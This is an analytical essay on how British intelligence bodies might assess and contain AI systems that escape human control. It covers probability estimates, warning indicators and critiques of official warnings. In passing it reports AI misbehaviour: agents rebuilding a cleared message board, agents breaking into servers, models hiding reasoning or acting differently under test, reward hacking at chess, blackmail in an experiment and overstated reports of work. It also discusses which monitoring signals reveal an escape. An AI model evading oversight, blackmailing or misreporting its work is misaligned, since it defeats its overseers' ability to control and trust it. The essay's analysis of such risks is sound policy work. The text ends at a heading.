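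The method assesses an adversary's capability to do harm and intention to do it. MI5's *Threat Levels*, a public explanation of how officials judge the danger of terrorism, lists both factors, along with timescale and the available intelligence. Suppose MI5 hears that a man has talked about attacking a railway station. An informant who knows him can report whether he is serious. Intercepted messages may show him asking how to make explosives, and shop records may show whether he has bought the ingredients. His past and earlier attacks by people like him are also relevant. MI5 admits that specific, reliable information is rare and that it usually has to judge from fragments.

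Officials also turn such judgements into numbers for the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies Britain might face. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and express the result as a percentage. For floods and accidents, which nobody intends, they use data and modelling instead.

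The method can go badly wrong even when the adversary is human. In May 2005 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which is based in MI5 and assesses terrorist threats, judged that there was "not a group with both the current intent and the capability" to attack Britain. According to Dawn's *UK intelligence ruled out bombings*, *The New York Times* later obtained the assessment from a foreign intelligence service. The government lowered its alert status on 26 May. Six weeks later, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London.

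In its report on the bombings, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2006), the group of parliamentarians who oversee the services, examined whether the reduction had been justified. According to a passage quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, the main reason for the reduction was a lack of intelligence about a "current credible plot". That is a weaker claim than the one in the leaked assessment, because a plot can exist without anyone having intelligence about it. People detained abroad had mentioned one of the bombers in 2004, though only under a pseudonym. It would be even easier to mistake a lack of intelligence for the absence of a plot with AI, since an agency might never expect to receive intelligence about a model's plot.

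### Why intent is the hard part

McCallum said in 2025 that AI may never "mean" us harm, but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm", according to the House of Lords Library. Under the usual method, a threat requires intent, so an AI without intent is not a threat, however capable it becomes. That would exclude the risk McCallum described, so his analysts need something else to assess in place of intent.

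An agency could treat a runaway AI system as a hazard, like a flood. The choice of category can decide whether officials consider a risk. Under older rules for the UK government's National Risk Assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a hazard qualified if it had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. A threat qualified only if credible intelligence showed that potential perpetrators had both the intent and the capability. Under those rules, a runaway AI system might never have qualified as a threat, even if it was likely enough to qualify as a hazard.

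The 2023 risk register discussed AI among chronic risks, which do damage gradually, and gave misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples. It acknowledged that AI could also contribute to sudden emergencies, but it didn't mention AI acting outside human control.

Treating AI as a hazard like a flood also has a weakness, because AI agents can look for ways around a barrier. After OpenAI's staff cleared the agents' message board in July 2026, the agents built a new one within three days. Records of past behaviour may also be less useful for predicting AI than for predicting the weather, because an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

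A better substitute for intent is tendency, meaning how often a system does something in given circumstances. Analysts can measure a tendency without deciding whether software can have intentions, but it depends on the situation as well as the system. A man who wants to bomb a station on Monday probably still wants to on Tuesday, whereas changing a few lines of an agent's instructions can greatly alter what it does. An analyst who reports a tendency therefore has to specify the model, instructions, tools and safeguards, and reconsider the figure when any of them changes.

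### What could replace informants and intercepts?

Informants lose most of their value, because an AI system has no associates who know its plans. Employees of the company that built it can still report that managers ignored an alarm or shortened a test. Such reports are useful, but they are mainly evidence about the company rather than the AI system.

Intercepts keep some of their value when there is no human adversary. The agents in the July incident left each other messages in plain language, and many models write out their reasoning. Reading either is similar to reading a suspect's letters. But a model may leave important things out of its written reasoning, as Google's training accident showed.

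Past behaviour is less useful for assessing the threat from an AI model than the threat from a person. A convicted terrorist is the same person when he leaves prison, but developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have little in common with its predecessor even if it has the same name.

AI models are easier to study than human suspects in one respect, because researchers can put a model in the same situation many times and count how often it does something dangerous. MI5 can't do that with a person. Test results could therefore provide most of the evidence about a model's capability and much of the evidence about its tendencies. AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The weaknesses of these tests would also weaken any assessment that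 relies on them.

Developers' logs would show what AI agents do in real work, but an agency would need access to them and some assurance that the agent hadn't been able to edit them. Incident reports would cover more companies in less detail. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, including through changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had yet to work out the details, so an assessment written that autumn couldn't rely on receiving such reports regularly.

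Computing records are valuable because they don't come from the agent and often don't come from its developer either. A cloud company knows which accounts are using its servers and for how long. If a developer's log shows that a job ended on Friday but the cloud company is still charging for it on Monday, the discrepancy is worth investigating, though the cause will usually be mundane. These records would also miss an agent running on a hospital's hijacked servers, because the hospital owns them and no unfamiliar customer would appear on a bill.

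Each source is most useful as a check on another. In the hospital example, an analyst could get the time of the break-in from the hospital's network traces, then use a developer's log to see what its agent was supposedly doing at that time and the cloud records to see whether another copy was running. If the log and the cloud records disagreed, the analyst would learn more from comparing them than from reading either alone.

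Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, already combines sources in roughly this way. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of threats up to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public information. But it covers threats that AI enables, so the analysts can still study the aims of human hackers.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) is supposed to bring this kind of evidence together and, in McCallum's words, "separate the bluster from the realities". Khanna reports that it will produce all-source assessments, which draw on every kind of secret and open information.

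The mix of staff is very well suited to assessing the misuse of AI. The National Crime Agency's specialists know about criminals and the NCSC's know about hackers, while AISI's have spent the most time testing whether models work around their overseers. An assessment of AI acting on its own will therefore probably depend heavily on AISI's staff, although the NCSC is also working with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

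AITAC is modelled on JTAC, which dates from 2003. According to MI5's *Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre*, JTAC brings together experts from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. It reports to the head of MI5 but makes its assessments independently. It also sets the national terrorism threat level. The UK government's *Threat Levels* (2006), which made the system public, explained that JTAC informs ministers of its decision. This independence would matter at least as much for AITAC, because ministers who want investment from AI companies have a reason to prefer a reassuring assessment.

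The older centre can learn from a long record. When it was new, it could study the attacks of 11 September 2001 and decades of terrorism connected with Northern Ireland, and it has since seen many plots succeed or fail. The national threat level moved between "substantial" and "severe" five times between July 2019 and February 2022. More recently, it rose to "severe" after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, in north London, as Black Country Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work* describes. Analysts can review each decision and ask whether it was right.

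AITAC begins with a handful of incidents from 2026, most of them involving one company's models. People ended all of them, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if people couldn't end one. AITAC also doesn't know how many times agents have done similar work without incident, so it can't calculate an incident rate.

JTAC also benefits from working closely with MI5's counter-terrorism branch, whose officers can investigate a suspect further. The nearest equivalent for AI is AISI, which can run a new test when analysts have a question but cannot make a company hand over a model or its logs.

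When he launched AITAC, McCallum said he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" in 30 years at MI5 and had learned to judge them soberly. That experience is a good reason to trust his judgement of a terrorist plot, because he found out whether many of those threats were real and could learn from the result. He has had almost no chance to learn about runaway AI this way.

### The probability yardstick

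The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven standard phrases that British analysts use to say how likely something is, each with an approximate probability range. Analysts use words because a figure such as 55% might look more precise than the evidence allows.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
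| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the information behind it, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They might call a danger they have studied for decades "highly unlikely" with high confidence, and use the same phrase with low confidence when they have little evidence and could soon change their minds. Any present judgement about AI escaping control would probably warrant low confidence.

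McCallum's 2025 warning describes "potential future risks" from AI systems that "may" evade control. Neither "potential" nor "may" is on the yardstick. The government also warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making it clear. McCallum's warning has the same defect, so nobody can check it against events.

McCallum broke no rule by speaking loosely, because a speech isn't an intelligence assessment. But secrecy doesn't prevent the services from using the yardstick in public. Defence Intelligence has used "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" in its published assessments of the war in Ukraine. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) uses the same vocabulary for AI, judging it "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and "highly likely" to make those actors faster and more efficient.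 The services have not published comparable judgements about AI acting on its own.

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) requires a judgement to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events could in principle contradict it. According to the government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, these standards apply to everyone in its intelligence analysis profession who does all-source work, which should include AITAC's analysts. This invented judgement would meet the standards: "It is highly unlikely that an AI agent will run for more than a week on servers its developer can't control before the end of 2028."

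A vaguer forecast that AI will "evade oversight" would cause arguments even if it included a date and a probability. The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", a much lower threshold than the two international reports set. RAND, a research organisation that the government commissioned to study such incidents, recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Without them, AITAC could call the Hugging Face break-in a loss of control, AISI could call it something milder, and both could claim that their forecasts were right.

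Even a well-written forecast can't be scored from one event. If an event that analysts called "highly unlikely" happens, they may have been wrong, or it may be one of the 10% to 20% of such events that the phrase allows for. A fair score needs many forecasts, to see whether about that share of the events took place. AITAC could build a record faster by forecasting smaller things, such as whether a model will pass all of AISI's self-replication tasks by a certain date. Poor results would be a useful warning, though good results wouldn't prove that AITAC could forecast a catastrophe.

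### A worked estimate

The following figures are illustrative, not any agency's estimate. Suppose analysts want to estimate the chance that a particular AI system will evade its developer's oversight within two years. They think there is a 60% chance that it has the ability. If it does, they think there is a 30% chance that the tools and access people provide will give it the opportunity. If it has both the ability and the opportunity, they think there is a 10% chance that it will try. For simplicity, they assume that such an attempt would succeed.

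The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018, or about 2%, which the yardstick calls a "remote chance".

The analysts would probably be least sure of the last figure, how often a new model would try, because it stands in for intent. Raising it from 10% to 50% would raise the answer to 9%, close to "highly unlikely", and lowering it to 1% would reduce the answer to about 0.2%. Two careful analysts could reasonably choose 1% and 50%, and their answers would then differ by a factor of fifty.

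Better evidence about ability would change the estimate much less, though tests of ability are the easiest to run. Even if tests proved that the system could evade oversight, the 60% would become 100% and the estimate in this example would rise only to 3%, which is still in the lowest band.

The multiplication works only if analysts estimate each figure assuming the earlier conditions hold. They shouldn't take the 10% from a test of much weaker models, because systems capable of evading oversight may try to do so more or less often than weaker ones.

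The 1.8% estimate also covers only one system. If 20 systems each had that chance of evading oversight and were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 30%, or "unlikely". They wouldn't be independent in practice. If all 20 were copies of one model with the same safeguards, they would tend to fail together, and the chance would be nearer 1.8%. An agency would need to know how similar the systems were to choose between these estimates.

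A "remote chance" can still deserve a government's attention. A likelihood of 1.8% would score 3 out of 5 on the risk register's scale, because the register covers unlikely emergencies and gives its top score to anything above 25%. That likelihood is also 360 times the old minimum for hazards, which was 1 in 20,000. How much to spend on prevention would depend on the harm, which the register scores separately and this calculation leaves out.

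### Which warning signs would be useful?

The government's analytical standards encourage analysts to name indicators that would change how uncertain they are. For AI, these could be signs of change in ability, opportunity or tendency, the three parts of the estimate. Evidence of growing ability might include a model passing the last stages of AISI's self-replication tests. Opportunity would increase if companies gave agents administrator access to more systems or let them spend money without approval. To track tendency, analysts could repeat the same sabotage tests on each new model and record how often it secretly interferes.

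They would also want signs that an escape is already happening, such as an active login that doesn't belong to any known employee, computing bills that don't match a developer's records, or two agents exchanging messages through a service built for something else. The last of these happened at OpenAI weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

A useful indicator appears often when something is wrong and rarely otherwise. In the same illustration, 100 of every 1,000 systems would try to evade oversight if they could. If unexplained gaps appear in the logs of 60 of those 100, and of 180 of the 900 harmless systems because logging software often fails, then 60 of the 240 systems with gaps would try to evade oversight. A gap therefore raises the chance that a system would try from 10% to 25%. The overall estimate rises from 1.8% to 4.5%, which is still a "remote chance".

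Suppose the analysts look for a sign that harmless systems rarely produce, such as a log entry that contradicts the network's own record. If it appeared in 60 of the dangerous systems but only 18 of the harmless ones, the chance that a system would try would rise to 77%, and the overall estimate to about 14%. Both signs appear in the same number of dangerous systems, but the second is far more informative because it causes fewer false alarms.

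Real analysts wouldn't have such clear numbers, and some obvious indicators would mislead them, as the fall in suspicious remarks could have during Google's training accident. Reports of near misses will also probably increase when the government makes reporting easier, even if agents behave no worse. Analysts could allow for this by counting near misses per thousand monitored tasks, if companies disclosed how many tasks they monitor. Otherwise AITAC could end up tracking an indicator that doesn't reflect the threat, like the KGB officers who counted lit windows at the Ministry of Defence.

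Speed also makes assessment difficult. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are used to. AITAC would do better to agree in advance which signs would change its assessment than to debate them once an agent is already on a network.

### One version of the truth?

Constantin explains that the "single version of the truth" McCallum promised from AITAC is meant to stop departments from offering competing views. This aim is reasonable because a minister who receives three assessments can pick the most convenient one, and officials can spend a crisis arguing about whose facts are correct.

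But experts disagree widely about loss of control, and an agreed assessment could hide that disagreement from the people who most need to know about it. Suppose AISI's specialists put the chance of a serious incident at 30% and analysts from another agency put it at 2%. They might settle on 16%, a figure neither group believes. A minister who read "highly unlikely" would not know that some of the best-informed people thought the danger was nearly twice as great. The 2005 assessment of terrorism also gave ministers a clear, shared answer.

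The common standards already guard against this, at least on paper. When departments can't resolve a significant disagreement, analysts should tell the people they advise. They should also test competing hypotheses systematically, especially when an unlikely outcome would have a severe impact, as a loss of control would.

AITAC could therefore aim for a single account of the facts, such as which models were involved in an incident and what they did, but report separate forecasts where its experts disagree. In the example above, it could tell ministers that one agency sees a "remote chance" of the incident, and that AISI gives a higher estimate, "unlikely", because it expects models to try more often. Ministers would then know what evidence might settle the disagreement and could ask AISI to test for it.

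## Are the official warnings exaggerated, fair or too mild?

McCallum's 2025 warning has held up well. He said AI systems might evade human oversight, and within a year agents at OpenAI had done so, though only temporarily. MI6's claim that recursive self-improvement is "imminent" is harder to defend, because the public evidence supports it only if the phrase means something fairly modest. Some critics think the services are lending their authority to weak science and company hype, while others think the services have understated a danger that could kill everyone.

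### Are the experiments too weak to rely on?

AISI's own researchers made one of the most careful criticisms, three months before McCallum's first warning. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues aims that its developers don't share. They thought the field was repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

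A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words as people do. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted his signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

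Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the AI studies. One much-repeated story has GPT-4 pretending to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and also did the browsing, because the model couldn't. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as "hacks", although they might just have been bad moves. (Summerfield and colleagues accept that one model in that study, o3, did try to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.)

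They also think that sinister cover stories make ordinary behaviour look alarming. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two without worrying anyone. The same wavering looks like self-preservation when the conflicting instructions are to finish a job and to shut down. They compare a model in such a story to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't predict what he will do off stage.

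These criticisms seriously weaken the evidence available in 2025, and some of that evidence is still being repeated. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026), an article about Metreweli's speech, describes the blackmail experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened in most runs to reveal an engineer's affair if he replaced it. Lin adds that Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort.

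But McCallum hadn't cited any experiments, so flaws in them don't refute his warning. Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. Some later work comes closer to their standard. The o3 experiment on reward-seeking compared two copies of a model that had learned opposite things about their grader, which is the sort of control condition Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The 2026 sabotage scenario is more open to their objection, because the researchers adjusted it while looking for failures.

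The agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked real servers, and nobody had given them a fictional scenario about an affair or a shutdown. The break-in affected the company in the same way whether or not the agents "wanted" anything.

### Will ordinary safeguards be enough?

More broadly, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They think this will take decades because companies have to build products with each new method, and people and institutions then have to change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

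They think this slowness is a protection, because people will let an AI system make important decisions only after it has proved itself in less important ones, and would probably notice a badly misaligned system long before it had much power. They would deal with the remaining risk through familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. They would also rather make society more resilient than plan around a superintelligence.

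The July incident supports part of this. Better monitoring and a properly isolated network would probably have prevented most of the damage, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend much the same precautions. But the agents got their access through flaws in a network during a test, rather than by first earning trust in minor jobs, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Slow adoption limits the power that people knowingly give to agents, but it does little about access that agents obtain by themselves.

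The argument is also weaker inside AI companies than in hospitals or banks. A developer can use a new model for its own research without having to persuade cautious customers, and people who worry about AI self-improvement expect problems to start there.

### Security language and security budgets

Some scholars object to the word "security" itself. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitisation" for the process in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. The government can then take emergency measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, often with more secrecy and less debate. Their argument is about the effects of calling something a threat, so it can apply even when the danger is real.

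Britain's treatment of AI gives them some support. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 to emphasise security, it also removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. AITAC will use secret information, which will make its assessments difficult for outsiders to check. But McCallum asked for no emergency powers, and the House of Lords scheduled a public debate on what he had said. By the three scholars' own account, a speech like his is only an attempt at securitisation until its audience accepts it.

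The problem would become serious if ministers justified a decision about AI by citing an assessment that nobody else could read. They would rarely need to, because much of the evidence concerns commercial products and published tests, so AITAC could explain much of its reasoning without exposing an informant.

Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, is blunter about motives. He calls its officers "a subtype of civil servant" and writes that MI5's primary mission, alongside defending the state, is to survive "in a cutthroat public spending environment". A new threat plainly helps MI5 compete for public money.

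A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone has exaggerated, because MI5 would have the same motive if the danger were real. Autonomous AI would also have been an odd choice for raising money in 2025, when McCallum could point to Iranian plots and a growing caseload. He gave the subject 150 words and announced nothing. It is more reasonable to suspect exaggeration in 2026, when the warning came with a new centre inside MI5, in a field where AISI was already working.

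### Did MI5 neglect nearer threats?

Farah Pandith, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, approved of the attention to AI in McCallum's 2026 speech but thought he had understated the role of algorithms and social media in radicalising young people. He referred only in passing to "polarizing algorithms", though he did mention that MI5 was investigating a 13-year-old. In her view, governments have done far too little since 2001 to understand how children and adolescents become extremists.

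She also noticed that he never used the word "hate". Hate crimes in England and Wales had risen by 7% in the year to March 2026, with religious hate crimes against Muslims up 15% and those against Jewish people up 10%. Adler's main complaint was that MI5 was unprepared for the next foreign terrorist threat.

Officials can count these harms, but not yet those from AI that acts on its own, so the critics have a point about proportion. But they don't show that AI displaced the other subjects. McCallum gave most prominence to hostile states, and MI5 used its resources mainly to counter them and terrorism. The algorithms that worry Pandith are often AI systems too, though much less capable than the kind McCallum had in mind.

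Misuse of AI is also a nearer and growing threat. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, gave MPs this comparison on 30 November, days after a cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. In the same session he warned about AI systems that could build themselves.

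The attack figures are evidence about people using AI as a tool, which is a separate risk from AI evading oversight. The figures would be the same even if no AI system had ever evaded its overseers.

### The case that the warnings are too mild

ControlAI, a campaign group that more than 100 parliamentarians support, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The House of Lords Library describes superintelligent AI as a hypothetical system that could outcompete people in all cognitive tasks. ControlAI argues that nobody knows how to control such a system. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but people who lost control of a system that could outthink them might never get a second attempt, and the result could be human extinction. In that case, governments that waited for clear evidence of danger would act too late.

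If that is right, even the word "evade" is misleading, because it suggests that people would still be in charge and looking for an escaped program.

The usual reason to expect such a system goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. He argued that because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his prediction of an "intelligence explosion" after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

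GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, gives the modern version of this argument in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. Those copies would then help to build better systems. GovAI thinks this could compress years of progress into months. Good ideas may become harder to find and some tasks may be difficult to automate, but GovAI cites preliminary evidence that the feedback from AI building better AI could overcome both.

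Some people inside the companies are much more alarmed than the services have sounded. Lin reports that Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

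Hubinger sees more of the technology than almost anyone outside the companies, so his opinion deserves attention, but it is a personal estimate with no calculation that others can check. A 10% chance counts as "highly unlikely" on the official yardstick, which seems a strange description when the outcome is human extinction.

Anthropic also told prospective investors in October that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every danger it can think of.

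By late November the prime minister had gone further than McCallum. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes AISI's letter to him, which concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

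This second judgement is the best official support for the view that the services have been too mild. McCallum spoke about what AI might do, whereas AISI was assessing whether the defences would work. Woollacott adds newer AISI figures showing that the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year instead of nearly threefold, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

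A warning about something that doesn't exist yet can also be useful. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer recalled the philosopher Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days at a time when they could keep one alive for only two, so the limit was in place before anyone could break it.

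However, Warnock's committee could set its limit in days, and nobody has an equally clear measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. ControlAI explains persuasively why a mistake might be irreversible, but is much less persuasive about when the danger will arrive. McCallum's cautious wording is easier to defend if the systems that worry ControlAI are 20 years away than if they are two years away.

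### How an outside check can help

AI companies have an interest in making their models sound frightening, because it also makes them sound powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It said it had limited access because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. A sceptic could fairly have called this marketing.

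Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguished between finding flaws in software and exploiting them to break in, two skills that the announcement made easy to confuse. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

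Epoch AI found that part of Anthropic's claim was sound and part remained open, which is more useful than a verdict of "hype" or "not hype". A hospital that took the review seriously would hurry to fix the weaknesses it already knew about, because attackers could now use them to break in more easily. Epoch AI did its review without access to secret information, but outsiders can't check a claim by MI5 or MI6 in the same way if the service won't define it.

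### Is recursive self-improvement "imminent"?

Whether MI6's claim is accurate depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Lin explains it as AI helping to build better AI, which is already happening rather than imminent.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published five days before Metreweli spoke, defines "recursive self-improvement" more strictly, as fully automated AI research that needs no human intervention. AISI calls the growing use of AI in research "AI R&D automation". It reports that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It says the future pace is uncertain, and that there are reasons to expect both slower and faster progress.

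Specialists haven't settled where ordinary AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins. Jackson treats the question as open in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. According to CSET, some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as people using tools.

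Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how well Claude judges its own work. The figure also doesn't show whether Claude was leading the harder or easier parts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably hand over tasks they think an agent can manage, so the rate for all research tasks of that length may be lower.

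Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested the harder skill of inventing a better way to train a model. It compared the models' results with a recent human invention. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method. Two newer models, which already knew about it, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

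The models' reports on their work also overstated their results. If AI systems ran the research cycle without people, each system would have to rely on such reports to decide what to build next.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the agents' papers. Research & Development World cautions that the sample was tiny, the reviewers knew machines had written the papers, and members of the core team had already said publicly that they thought imminent self-improvement unlikely.

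Research & Development World also reports that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5 on frontier AI research. This may partly explain the model's 2% score in Epoch AI's test. If so, the score is a poor guide to what Anthropic's own staff can do with an unrestricted model. Outside testers may be underestimating the companies' systems for the same reason.

These results are compatible, because the companies measured how much of the existing work AI can do, while Epoch AI measured whether it can do one of the parts that people find hardest. This difference greatly affects how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI does 26% of the work instantly, the project still takes 74 days, which is about a third faster. If AI does 90%, it takes ten days, and at 99% it takes one. (This leaves out the time that real experiments need on computers.) Most of the acceleration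 comes from the last few per cent of the work, which may well include inventing new methods.

"Imminent" could therefore mean at least three things:

- AI will soon lead most of the routine work, while people choose the direction. The company figures support this fairly well.
- AI will soon be able to do the whole job of a researcher. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months after Metreweli's speech, but that is a target and companies miss targets.
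- AI will soon run the whole cycle without people. The public tests don't show this, although they can't rule it out for unreleased models.

Many people who work at the companies expect the stronger version. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said the companies were close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic also warned that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they have also chosen to work at companies whose plans depend on automating AI research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the companies as pursuing this automation while warning about it.

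Lin reports that MI6 is tracking "unprecedented leaps in capability", so Metreweli may have had secret evidence. She may also have been repeating what AI companies told her. She did not say whether she meant that AI will soon do most of the work of building AI or that people are about to become unnecessary. On the public evidence, the first claim is reasonable but the second is too strong.

### What does it cost to be wrong?

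A warning can do harm by being too strong or too weak, and a simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how the two compare. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that an AI system outside human control causes Britain a £100 billion loss. The average loss is then £100 million a year. If preparation would cut that by a fifth, it would save an average of £20 million a year, and spending up to that amount each year would be worthwhile.

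| Yearly chance of the loss | Average yearly loss | Justified spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | £1 million | £200,000 |
| 0.01% | £10 million | £2 million |
| 0.1% | £100 million | £20 million |
| 1% | £1 billion | £200 million |

Suppose the services warn loudly and the government spends £20 million a year in response, but the true chance of harm is only 0.001%. The government gets £200,000 of protection and wastes the other £19.8 million. If instead the services stay quiet and the government spends nothing, but the true chance is 1%, it saves £20 million but gives up £200 million of protection, a net loss of £180 million a year. In this example, under-warning costs about nine times as much as over-warning.

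That seems to favour the stronger warning, but the same reasoning would justify spending money to prevent any imaginable disaster, as long as it is large enough. The wasted £19.8 million could also have gone towards preventing the hate crimes that Pandith wanted McCallum to discuss. And if a service keeps warning about things that don't happen, ministers may take it less seriously when it has evidence of a real plot.

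The answer depends on the probability, and nobody can yet defend an estimate of it. The two careful analysts whose estimates differed by a factor of fifty would disagree here about whether to spend £20 million or £1 billion. Hubinger's estimate of one in ten over a decade is about 1% a year, and the loss he has in mind is far greater than £100 billion. Someone who finds the scenario implausible would spend nothing. The few incidents so far can't show who is right, because people ended each one before it caused a loss anywhere near this large.

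The one-fifth reduction in losses from preparation is also a guess. If preparation cut the loss by only 2%, the justified spending at a 0.1% chance would fall from £20 million to £2 million.

A minister could instead start with the price and work out how likely the loss would have to be to justify it. Spending £20 million a year would be justified if the chance of the loss were at least 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, a year. But some of that money would also protect against human attackers, for example by making hospital servers more secure. If £15 million of it was worth spending for that reason alone, the risk of AI acting by itself would only have to justify the other £5 million, and a chance of 1 in 4,000 a year would be enough.

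## What would it take to detect and contain an AI system outside human control?

No organisation could contain a spreading AI system alone, so several would have to pool what they know within hours. The developer knows what its model can do and what task it was last given. A cloud company knows who is renting its servers, a victim such as a hospital knows what has gone wrong on its network, and an intelligence agency may know whether a foreign state is involved. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that officials were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

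The British government had commissioned a study of the problem well before then. The resulting RAND Europe report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found weaknesses at every stage of a response. Governments and developers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Developers' published safety rules set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough.

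Somani and colleagues also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They therefore want developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible".

### What a day's delay costs

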